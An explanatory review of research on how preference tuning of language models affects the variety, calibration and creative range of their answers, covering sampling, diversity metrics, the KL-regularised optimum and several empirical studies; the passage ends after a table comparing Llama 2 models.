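# Measured effects of preference tuning on the diversity, calibration and creative range of language models

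## How assistants are trained and how the variety of their answers is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers turn it into a chat assistant through further training, much of which uses judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better. Researchers call this preference tuning. It makes models far more useful to talk to, but a tuned model might lose variety and give nearly the same answer every time. It might also lose calibration, the agreement between its confidence and its accuracy. Finally, it might lose creative range, so that its stories and ideas all resemble each other.

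Researchers disagree about whether those costs are real, and part of the disagreement is about measurement. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning on human preferences left a model's answers to a given prompt much less varied than training on example answers did. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted only variety among answers of adequate quality ("effective" diversity) and found that preference-tuned models scored higher. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed one family of models through its training and found that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data. Each result depends on which training stages the researchers compared and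 what their metric counted as a difference between two answers.

### Predicting and sampling text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the software always picks the most probable token, a prompt gets the same answer every time. Variety comes from sampling, which means drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities.

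Raising the temperature, T, spreads probability more evenly across the possible next tokens, and lowering it favors the most probable ones. The model produces a raw score for each token, and the software divides the scores by T before converting them to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Two other common settings exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

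Randomness at each token does not guarantee variety in whole answers, because a model can vary its choice of synonyms and still make the same point every time. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore distinguishes token-level diversity from the diversity of complete outputs, and reports that imitation training and reward-based training affect the two differently.

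### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model, which only predicts the next token of text. The main training run for Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every stage, covered about 6 trillion tokens. Given a question, a base model may continue the text with an answer or with more questions, as if the text came from a web page of exam problems.

Everything after that is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them, token by token. Kirk and colleagues used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. Datasets have since grown. The Think line of Olmo 3 models trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions, all from two other language models. SFT involves no comparison between answers, so it is not preference tuning, but preferences can still enter indirectly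 if the examples come from a preference-tuned model. For example, the Instruct line of Olmo 3 learned partly from answers by GPT-4, which had been preference-tuned.

Preference tuning proper takes two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a language model with an extra output that returns a single number, and training pushes that number up for the preferred answer in each pair. Kirk and colleagues fitted theirs to about 64,000 comparisons of summaries. The SFT model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm (in their case proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts probability towards answers that score well. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is

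R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β × KL

where RM is the reward model's score and KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. This second term is the KL penalty. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a β of zero leaves it free to chase the reward. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05. Their penalty charges for distance from the SFT model and not from the base model, so it does nothing to restore variety that SFT has already removed.

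Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities are measured against their values before this training.

The last stage in many recent recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a maths problem matches the reference answer or a program passes its tests. Because the reward doesn't come from anyone's preferences, RLVR is not preference tuning, even though it can use the same algorithms as RLHF. This overlap causes some confusion. Shypula and colleagues list GRPO, a relative of PPO, among preference-tuning methods, but Olmo 3 was trained using a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

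Developers usually release the final model under a name such as "instruct" or "chat", but models with these names have been trained in quite different ways. When Shypula and colleagues sorted released models by training method, they put Llama-2-7b-chat under reinforcement learning and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under DPO. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled from OLMo 2, whose final Instruct model went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. The training of its successor, Olmo 3 Instruct, is more complicated still, because its SFT stage starts from the Think line's SFT model instead of the base model. Comparing a base model with an "instruct" model therefore measures the effect of all post-training. Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires the checkpoints in between.

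### What the metrics count

A model's answers can vary within a prompt or across prompts, and the same metric can measure either kind of diversity. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They measured diversity within a prompt by scoring each set of 16 and averaging the 500 scores. To measure diversity across prompts, they pooled one answer from each prompt and scored the pool. A model that always gives the same suitable answer to a given question has no diversity within a prompt but plenty across prompts. Low diversity across prompts suggests a different problem, such as the model using the same style whatever the question. Most research on diversity loss concerns diversity within a prompt, which is also what people rely on when they ask the same question several times.

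The choice of metric matters at least as much. The table scores three possible sets of four answers a model might give to "name a fruit". The first two columns of figures give the share of words, and of adjacent word pairs, that are distinct. In the last two columns, answers count as identical if they name the same fruit and as completely different if they don't.

| Four answers | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs | Mean distance | Vendi score |
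|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apple"; "An apple, of course"; "I would pick the apple"; "My answer is apple" | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| "The fruit is apple"; the same sentence with mango, plum and fig | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| "The fruit is apple" twice; "The fruit is mango" twice | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

If one model says "apple" in four different ways and another names four different fruits in the same stock sentence, the first has more lexical diversity (variety of wording) but no semantic diversity (variety of meaning), which the second has. A study that reported only one of these measures could rank either model as more diverse, depending on the measure.

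The word columns are the simplest metric, distinct n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n tokens. The score divides the number of different n-grams in the set by the total number. Its known flaw is length. Each further word adds to the total, but it adds to the count of different words only if it has not come up before, so long texts score lower. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, drew texts of various lengths from one fixed distribution of words, and the score fell sharply as length grew although nothing else had changed. Their expectation-adjusted version, EAD, divides instead by the number of different tokens to expect in a random draw of the same length:

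EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

N is the number of different tokens, C the total number of tokens and V the vocabulary size. Liu and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens in their length experiment, which gives a divisor of about 8,500 for a text of 10,000 tokens. For four short answers about fruit, the adjustment is negligible. The formula assumes that every token is equally likely, which is far from true of real language, so the correction may not be exact. Liu and colleagues advise checking how scores change with length before relying on it. In their tests on ten dialogue systems, a small sample, the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another.

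Like the plain score, EAD pools all the tokens in a set, so a model loses points for repeating itself within one long answer just as it does for repeating itself across answers.

Researchers use sentence embeddings to measure how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model such as Sentence-BERT (SBERT) converts each text to a vector, and texts with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. SBERT diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is 0 if all the vectors coincide and close to 1 if the answers have little in common. In principle, rewording an answer hardly changes the score. But an embedding model would place a sentence about apples fairly close to one about mangoes, so real scores for the second row of the table would be well below 1. Embedding models can also give a statement and its denial very similar vectors,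 because the two share a topic and nearly all their words.

The third metric detects contradictions between answers using natural language inference (NLI), the task of predicting whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Stasaski and Hearst (2022) proposed using NLI to measure the diversity of a model's responses in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*. Karouzos and colleagues calculate the similarity of two answers as the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions, and the diversity score as one minus the mean similarity. A score near 0 means that the answers entail each other, 1 means they are neutral, and anything above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. Two unrelated stories score about 1 however different they are. A high score can also reflect either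 a real range of views or incoherence. The final Think model scored above 1 on PRISM, a set of prompts on contested values, and Karouzos and colleagues could not determine which of the two explained it.

The Vendi score answers a more intuitive question: how many really different answers does this set amount to? Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where the effective number of species is the exponential of the entropy of the species distribution. The recipe starts with a table K of similarities between all n answers, with 1 for identical and 0 for nothing in common. Divide it by n, find the eigenvalues λ, and compute

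Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

If four answers form two identical pairs, and the pairs have nothing in common with each other, K consists of two blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. After division by four, its eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the entropy is log 2 and the Vendi score is 2, the number of distinct answers. Mean pairwise distance can't be read as a count in this way, and it levels off as variety grows. In a large sample spread evenly over two, four and eight unrelated kinds of answer, the mean distance is roughly 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8.

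Rare answers have little effect on the Vendi Score. If 90 answers out of 100 say apple and 10 say mango, the score is about 1.4. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula with a parameter, the order, that sets how much weight rare items get. In this example, an order of 0.1 gives about 1.9 and an infinite order about 1.1. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and the infinite order for spotting duplicates. Most studies of language models use the standard version and tend to compute it from SBERT similarities. Karouzos and colleagues, who do this too, point out that its agreement with a score based directly on SBERT similarities is therefore expected and is not independent confirmation.

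### Testing the metrics against people

A diversity score is useful only if it matches what people would recognise as diversity. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, devised a way to check this. They asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt, making the content as varied as possible, and then to choose one response and rephrase it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. For example, when the prompt asks what someone missed in the first 20 minutes, the rephrased set includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", while the varied set includes both "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really".

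Distinct n-grams were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of set. Across three tasks (ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt), the rank correlation between score and kind was 0.33 to 0.57 for distinct n-grams and 0.59 to 0.77 for Sentence-BERT. For diversity ratings by other crowdworkers it was 0.63 to 0.85, so people did better than every automatic metric, though only slightly on the Reddit replies. In a pilot, however, raters were biased by quality and gave low-quality sets lower diversity ratings, so Tevet and Berant had to tell raters explicitly to ignore quality.

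Tevet and Berant ran a second test, in which language models wrote the responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, to see which scores tracked temperature. The order reversed, with distinct n-grams correlating with temperature at 0.76 to 0.91, against 0.65 to 0.80 for Sentence-BERT and 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text rather than its content. The models were of the GPT-2 generation, so the finding may not fully carry over to current ones, but it is still a reason to doubt that raising the temperature restores lost variety of meaning.

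Later papers sometimes cite this work for more than its results support. Tevet and Berant found that distinct n-grams were weak at measuring diversity of content, and they did not test an NLI metric, but Kirk and colleagues cite them as showing that distinct n-grams, SBERT and NLI diversity all align well with human evaluations. The evidence for SBERT is better, but it comes from short texts by human writers and one embedding model, whereas Karouzos and colleagues use a newer model on the output of language models.

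Newer proposals try to avoid embeddings. Khoriaty and colleagues give a base model all the responses in sequence and measure, in bits per byte, how surprising the last one is given the others. If the responses follow a pattern, the last one is easy to predict. Random noise would score highest on that measure alone, so they multiply it by a coherence term, which is high when the base model assigns each response a high probability on its own. On an enlarged version of Tevet and Berant's data, the best cut-off on this score sorted 84.6 per cent of the three-word-prompt sets correctly, against 89.7 per cent for Sentence-BERT. The score also trailed Sentence-BERT on the other eight tasks. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on this benchmark.

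Perhaps more usefully, they also found a flaw in the benchmark. The workers tended to pick a dramatic response to rephrase, so the low-diversity sets in part of the data contain unusually surprising text, which distorts any metric based on surprise. NoveltyBench, another recent benchmark, uses a trained classifier to group functionally equivalent answers, then counts the groups. Khoriaty and colleagues report that this classifier is right 79 per cent of the time, so a metric that agrees with it may simply be making the same mistakes. Programs allow a stricter standard. Shypula and colleagues treat two programs as the same if they return the same outputs on every test input.

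### How a comparison can mislead

Even a sound metric can mislead when two models' answers differ in something other than variety, such as length. Tuned models and base models often write answers of different lengths. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore cut all responses to a prompt to a common length, but they had to drop 111 of their 300 prompts because that length was too short. Karouzos and colleagues report that length does not explain their results. Their check compares tasks, averaged over 13 models, and finds that tasks with long answers are not systematically more diverse. It does not test what happens when one model writes longer answers than another to the same prompt.

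In Khoriaty and colleagues' length-matched data, EAD and SBERT diversity both fall after post-training, but Karouzos and colleagues find that the two measures move in opposite directions. On creative writing prompts, EAD rises from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while SBERT diversity falls from 0.54 to 0.20. They interpret this as varied wording around the same content, which fits the fall in SBERT. However, the base model's very low EAD may have another cause. Base models sampled at low temperature are prone to loops, and repetition within a long answer lowers EAD. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and allowed up to 32,768 tokens, while Khoriaty and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and capped responses at 100 tokens. The studies also used different models, so this explanation remains a guess.

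The same temperature may not suit both models. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 throughout, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. They found that moving the base model from its recommended settings to the shared ones lowered SBERT diversity by 11 per cent, EAD by 18 per cent and NLI diversity by 3 per cent. The gap between the base model and the Think model after SFT was 62 per cent, so temperature cannot account for most of it. However, the recommended settings include a top-p of 0.7, which excludes many less likely tokens, so the base model's unrestricted variety could be higher than measured under either group of settings.

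Prompt format is harder to hold constant. Assistants normally use a chat template, a fixed wrapper of markers around the user's message, and base models don't. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore gave the tuned models the template and the base model the bare prompt. This is the natural way to use each, but the models then differ in prompt format as well as training. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Yun and colleagues which found that chat templates reduce diversity by themselves. The bare prompt may also inflate the base model's diversity score, because without a cue to answer, some of its continuations will drift off topic and count as variety.

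Text that wanders can become incoherent and still score as diverse. On most metrics, even useless strings of random tokens are extremely diverse. One of Tevet and Berant's high-temperature story endings reads "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was", and no lexical metric would penalise it. Embedding-based metrics may not solve the problem. Shypula and colleagues note that models such as Sentence-BERT learned from human writing, and that nobody had established how well they capture the meaning of text ranging from the broken output of small models to the polished style of large ones. If broken text is scattered across the embedding space, a base model's incoherent outputs will raise its diversity score.

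A count of unique answers also depends on the sample size. Even the share of answers that are unique tends to fall as the sample grows, because repeats become more likely. Shypula and colleagues had this problem when they looked only at valid programs, because some models produce many more of them than others, so they compared pairs instead.

Finally, the choice of embedding model affects the measured loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues scored the diversity of correct solutions to MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, in three ways. Their figures show a loss from the base model to the final Instruct model of 70 per cent with a general-purpose sentence embedding, 62 per cent with an embedding model built for code, and 25 per cent with a comparison of the programs' syntax trees, which uses no embeddings.

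## The view that preference tuning narrows a model by design

Some researchers argue that preference tuning reduces variety because its training objective favors less varied output. They work out which model would score best on the objective and find that it is far more one-sided than the raters it learned from. This holds even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly and training runs to completion.

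### The best possible model under the objective

For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the answer probabilities π that maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model from which training starts. The KL term is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the tuned model's own answers y. A single distribution maximises this quantity:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

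where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In other words, ideal tuning keeps the reference model's answers and reweights them, by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. DPO aims at the same optimum. For any two answers A and B, Z cancels out and the odds are

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Developers usually fit reward models to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of a rater preferring A to B equal r(A) − r(B). If 55 per cent of raters prefer A, the reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often. With β at 1, the tuned model gives A 55 per cent of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to 7.4 to 1 and A's share to 88 per cent. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the odds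 are 55 to 1 and A's share is 98 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other majorities.

| Raters who prefer A | A's share, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) states that if a share p of raters prefers one answer to its only alternative, the optimal model gives that answer a probability proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β). The paper says β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. With an 80–20 split and β at 0.1, the majority answer gets 99.9999 per cent.

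They worry mainly about opinions. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage and three other policies get 20, 15 and 10 per cent. If the same rule applies to all four options, a model that starts with no preference among them and is trained with β = 0.1 will end up choosing the minimum wage more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Problem-solving could suffer too. If 60 per cent of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use classical constructions and 40 per cent use coordinates, the optimal model uses constructions 98 per cent of the time. When the problem needs coordinates, most additional samples will repeat the same failed approach.

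Slocum and colleagues also apply the proposition to choices that hardly matter, such as which of two synonyms to use, and conclude that the optimal model would pick one of them nearly every time. This overstates the effect if raters are indifferent, because a 50–50 split gives a reward gap of zero and leaves the odds where the reference model had them. But a fitted reward model will rarely give two synonyms exactly the same score, and the formula magnifies an accidental gap of 0.20 as much as a real one.

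There is also a case for amplifying majorities. If raters are all looking for the same right answer and sometimes pick the wrong one by mistake, a model that follows the majority is more reliable than a single rater. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this, putting disagreement between raters in their training data at 37 per cent and noting that researchers attribute much of it to noise. The proposition describes a real loss only where the minority has a view worth keeping, and preference data alone can't distinguish such a view from error.

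### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues name the KL penalty as the cause of diversity loss. This seems backwards, since the penalty is the only part of the objective that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that without the penalty, if 51 per cent of raters prefer answer A, the reward-maximising model gives A every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the maximisation of expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as a restraint that developers have to tune carefully.

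The two accounts use the same mathematics and differ mainly in what they call the cause. The KL penalty combines two terms. One rewards entropy, meaning spread, and the other rewards answers to which the reference model gives high probability. A single coefficient, β, sets the strength of both. The model can reproduce the raters' proportions only if the entropy term has a weight of 1, but setting β to 1 also ties the model firmly to the reference. Slocum and colleagues object to this coupling, and their training method gives each term a separate coefficient.

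Xiao and colleagues stress that the reference model's leanings also carry over. If both the reference model and the raters favour A by 70 to 30, the optimal model at β = 1 gives A 84 per cent of the time, because the formula multiplies the two preferences. They prove that this kind of bias remains even with a perfect reward model, and that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family doesn't remove it.

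With a penalty of any size, the tuned model can still produce every answer that the reference model could. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a proof that regularisation prevents mode collapse. The guarantee is of little practical use, since the minority answer in the 80–20 example has a probability of about one in a million.

### When the optimum is narrow and when it isn't

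GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat the formula as a target that training tries to match. They call the target diverse if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability, and they conclude that at common settings it often doesn't. In those cases, better optimisation, better data and more computing power would not help.

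According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the direction of the KL penalty matters less for diversity than the size of the reward gaps, the reference model's probabilities and the KL weight β. RLHF uses the "reverse" form, which averages over the tuned model's answers. Textbooks call it mode-seeking because it tends to fit one peak of a distribution and miss the others. The "forward" form averages over the reference model's answers and has a reputation for covering all the peaks, so some researchers have switched to it in the hope of preserving variety. The two forms do behave this way when the model is too simple to match its target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. A flexible model can match a two-humped target under either form. The forward penalty leads to a different optimum, but that optimum can be just as narrow.

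They then consider three cases. The first is the 55 per cent example with more extreme numbers. Two answers are equally likely under the reference model but have slightly different rewards. If the gap in reward is 0.1 and β is 0.001, which they describe as a common value, the better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

In the second case the rewards are equal, as they usually are in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1. The ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers then stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, because a rare correct method remains rare relative to a common one. But the optimal model also loses no variety among correct answers and only stops giving wrong ones. "Designed to mode collapse" is misleading here, since any imbalance among correct answers was already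 in the reference model. If RLVR does narrow the range of correct answers in practice, the cause must be something the formula leaves out.

In the third case both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, and the answer the tuned model favours depends on β. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer A, but the reference model gives B nine times as often. The two answers are equally likely after tuning when β equals the reward gap divided by the log of the starting odds, 0.20/2.20, or about 0.09. The tuned model favours A only when β is below this value. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a small simulation with two high-reward peaks. The rule predicted a switch at a β of 0.132, and the trained model's preference flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

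At the tie, the tuned model is more varied than the reference model, because the split has moved from 90–10 to 50–50. The objective therefore does not make narrowing inevitable. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a more general example, with a higher reward for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely. With that reward, the standard objective exactly recovers a target with two peaks. Whether preference tuning narrows a model thus depends on what raters reward, particularly whether they tend to favour answers that were already common.

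### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do favour common answers. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people like what they have seen before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They call the resulting tendency typicality bias and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y) + ε

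where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. The probability that a base model assigns to a text stands in for how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the exponent matters. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Typicality then breaks the tie, so the bias should matter most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good. A better reward model wouldn't help, because it would only reproduce the raters' taste more accurately. More ratings from the same kind of rater wouldn't help either. *Fine-Tuning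 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that mechanisms of this sort persist as preference datasets grow.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured each response's typicality as its average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and used a regression to predict from the difference in typicality which response in a pair had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. Each increase of one standard deviation in the typicality difference multiplied the odds that raters found the more typical response more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. Using all 28,283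 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered α to between 0.46 and 0.49.

The effect is statistically solid, but calling it a bias is debatable. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness and organisation, and a base model may well assign a lower probability to a muddled response than to a clear one. In that case, part of α reflects raters rewarding better writing.

The estimate is also hard to convert into an amount of narrowing, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer while the regression uses the average per token. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula with β at 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.7, which would turn a 60–40 split between two equally good answers into 94–6. But if both answers are 100 tokens long, an α of 0.57 on the average equals only 0.0057 on the total, so the exponent is about 1.06 and the split becomes 61–39. For ten-token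 answers, the exponent is 1.57. The bias could therefore be strong for one-line jokes and slight for essays, although an α estimated on HelpSteer's responses may not apply to either.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a simpler check, in which five base models, none trained on preferences, scored 2,500 pairs of responses from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. One dataset, UltraFeedback, contains judgements by GPT-4, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters. Agreement was weakest, at 51.6 to 56.4 per cent, on human comparisons of Reddit summaries.

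### An early controlled comparison

Kirk and colleagues trained on the same collection of Reddit comparisons. Their 2023 experiment was among the first to separate the effect of reward-based training from that of SFT, though its models are now several generations old. They compared an SFT version of LLaMA 7B with the RLHF model trained from it and with best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without changing the language model, so it helps show whether reinforcement learning has an effect of its own.

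Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF greatly reduced diversity within a prompt on EAD and SBERT, but made no meaningful difference on the NLI metric. Across prompts, the SFT model was only slightly more diverse than the RLHF model on EAD and SBERT. On their charts, SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 all scored roughly between 0.80 and 0.90 across prompts on EAD and between 0.70 and 0.80 on SBERT. Best-of-16 matched or exceeded SFT on both, so selecting answers with the reward model doesn't by itself make summaries of different posts more alike. Kirk and colleagues took the small drop across prompts under RLHF as the first rigorous evidence of mode collapse across prompts. They saw the same trends in five sizes of OPT, an older model family.

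The RLHF model also wrote better summaries, as judged by GPT-4. They beat human-written reference summaries more often than the SFT model's did, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, a type of text absent from the fine-tuning data. Kirk and colleagues therefore described a trade-off between generalisation and diversity. Their diversity scores included both good and bad samples, all drawn at temperature 1, so the scores can't show how much of the lost variety was worth having.

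Kirk and colleagues' second task was following general instructions. In initial experiments with models that another project, AlpacaFarm, had trained from the same LLaMA base, they found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected the metrics, which other researchers had designed for outputs of about a sentence, and pointed out that RLHF models tend to write longer answers. They may be right, but this task is closer to what people do with assistants than writing short summaries, where the loss was clear and the original post determines most of the content.

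The summary experiment fits the theory's first mechanism, the amplification of majorities, better than it fits typicality bias. Newer base models showed only a weak preference for the winning summaries in this kind of data. However, a β of 0.05 would magnify even a weak bias.

### How far trained models follow the formula

One result from Kirk and colleagues doesn't fit the theory well. They raised the KL penalty, expecting the model to stay closer to the more varied SFT model and so keep more of its diversity. Instead, its outputs for the same prompt became less diverse, and its performance fell. The formula describes the best possible model, and the most likely explanation is that PPO didn't reach it using a limited number of sampled summaries.

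A recent experiment matched the theory's prediction under conditions much closer to those the theory assumes. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of six cultural-value divides, such as individualism against collectivism. They applied RLHF to a Llama 3.1 model and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini. Each training question had only two possible answers, so they could calculate the reward and the KL term in the RLHF runs exactly, without sampling. With a weaker penalty or more training steps, the favoured side became more dominant in replies to neutral prompts. The models also became worse at arguing for the other side on request.

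Most runs in their study don't test whether tuning amplifies narrow majorities, because the training data usually treated one side as the unanimous choice. SFT on the favoured answers was also enough to produce the effect, with models choosing the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. One-sided training data can therefore narrow a model without any preference objective.

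The size of the effect is hard to calculate for commercial assistants. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. The 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues call common and the 0.01 to 0.1 that Slocum and colleagues report may therefore be closer in effect than they look. Developers can also stop training well before the optimum. Xiao and colleagues infer from public statements that OpenAI has limited the bias partly in this way, and point out that stopping early leaves the target unchanged. If developers drop the penalty altogether, as the Olmo 3 team did for RLVR, and all correct answers earn the same reward, the formula no longer has a single optimum. Any mixture of correct answers scores equally well, and which mixture the model learns depends on the details of training.

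The two-answer examples also leave out how many good answers there are. If a thousand different stories have rewards within 0.01 of each other, then at a β of 0.05 the formula changes the odds between any two by a factor of at most 1.22, and the tuned model can still produce all of them. If one story scores 0.5 higher than the rest, its odds against each of the others rise about 22,000-fold. Predicting the loss of diversity in a real assistant would require knowing how its reward model's scores vary among the good answers to a prompt, which can't be determined from raters' majorities on single pairs.

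## The view that mostly bad answers disappear

Other researchers accept that tuned models give more uniform answers but doubt that much of value has been lost. They think a large part of a base model's variety consists of answers nobody wants, such as wild guesses, digressions and programs that crash. If training removes those, a metric that counts every difference between answers will show a drop in diversity even though users are better off.

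### What an assistant is meant to do

Suppose a model assigns an 80 per cent probability to a claim being true. If asked repeatedly, a base model might say "yes" about 80 per cent of the time and "no" the rest, because it is meant to produce plausible text and both answers are plausible. According to this argument, an assistant should say "probably" every time, because it is meant to help the person asking.

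The assistant's consistent "probably" is more useful than the base model's varying answers. If the base model says "yes" 80 per cent of the time, "yes" has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, and the sampling is independent of the truth, then the base model is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. Saying "yes" every time would be right 80 per cent of the time, and "probably" also tells the user how far to rely on the answer. Yet any measure of diversity within a prompt would fall to zero. People who use base models for practical work often lower the temperature for much the same reason, so they give up variety too.

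All this depends on the model saying "probably". A less capable model may learn to give an unqualified "yes" every time, and then neither the wording nor the spread of repeated answers reflects the 20 per cent of doubt. The argument also works best for factual questions. A single story can't represent a range of stories the way "probably" represents a mixture of yes and no. On disputed questions, the nearest equivalent is an answer that sets out several positions.

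### One answer in place of several

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked for answers of that kind. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat, the assistant Meta built from it, on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.5, and GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The overlap between two answers is the number of word stems they share divided by the number of different stems in the pair, so higher overlap means less lexical diversity.

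| Model | Controversial: helpfulness | Overlap | Length | Open-ended: helpfulness | Overlap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 | 3.08 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Llama 2 base with instructions and examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 | 4.34 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 | 4.94 | 0.34 | 552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 0.45 | 98 | 4.90 | 0.36 | 355 |

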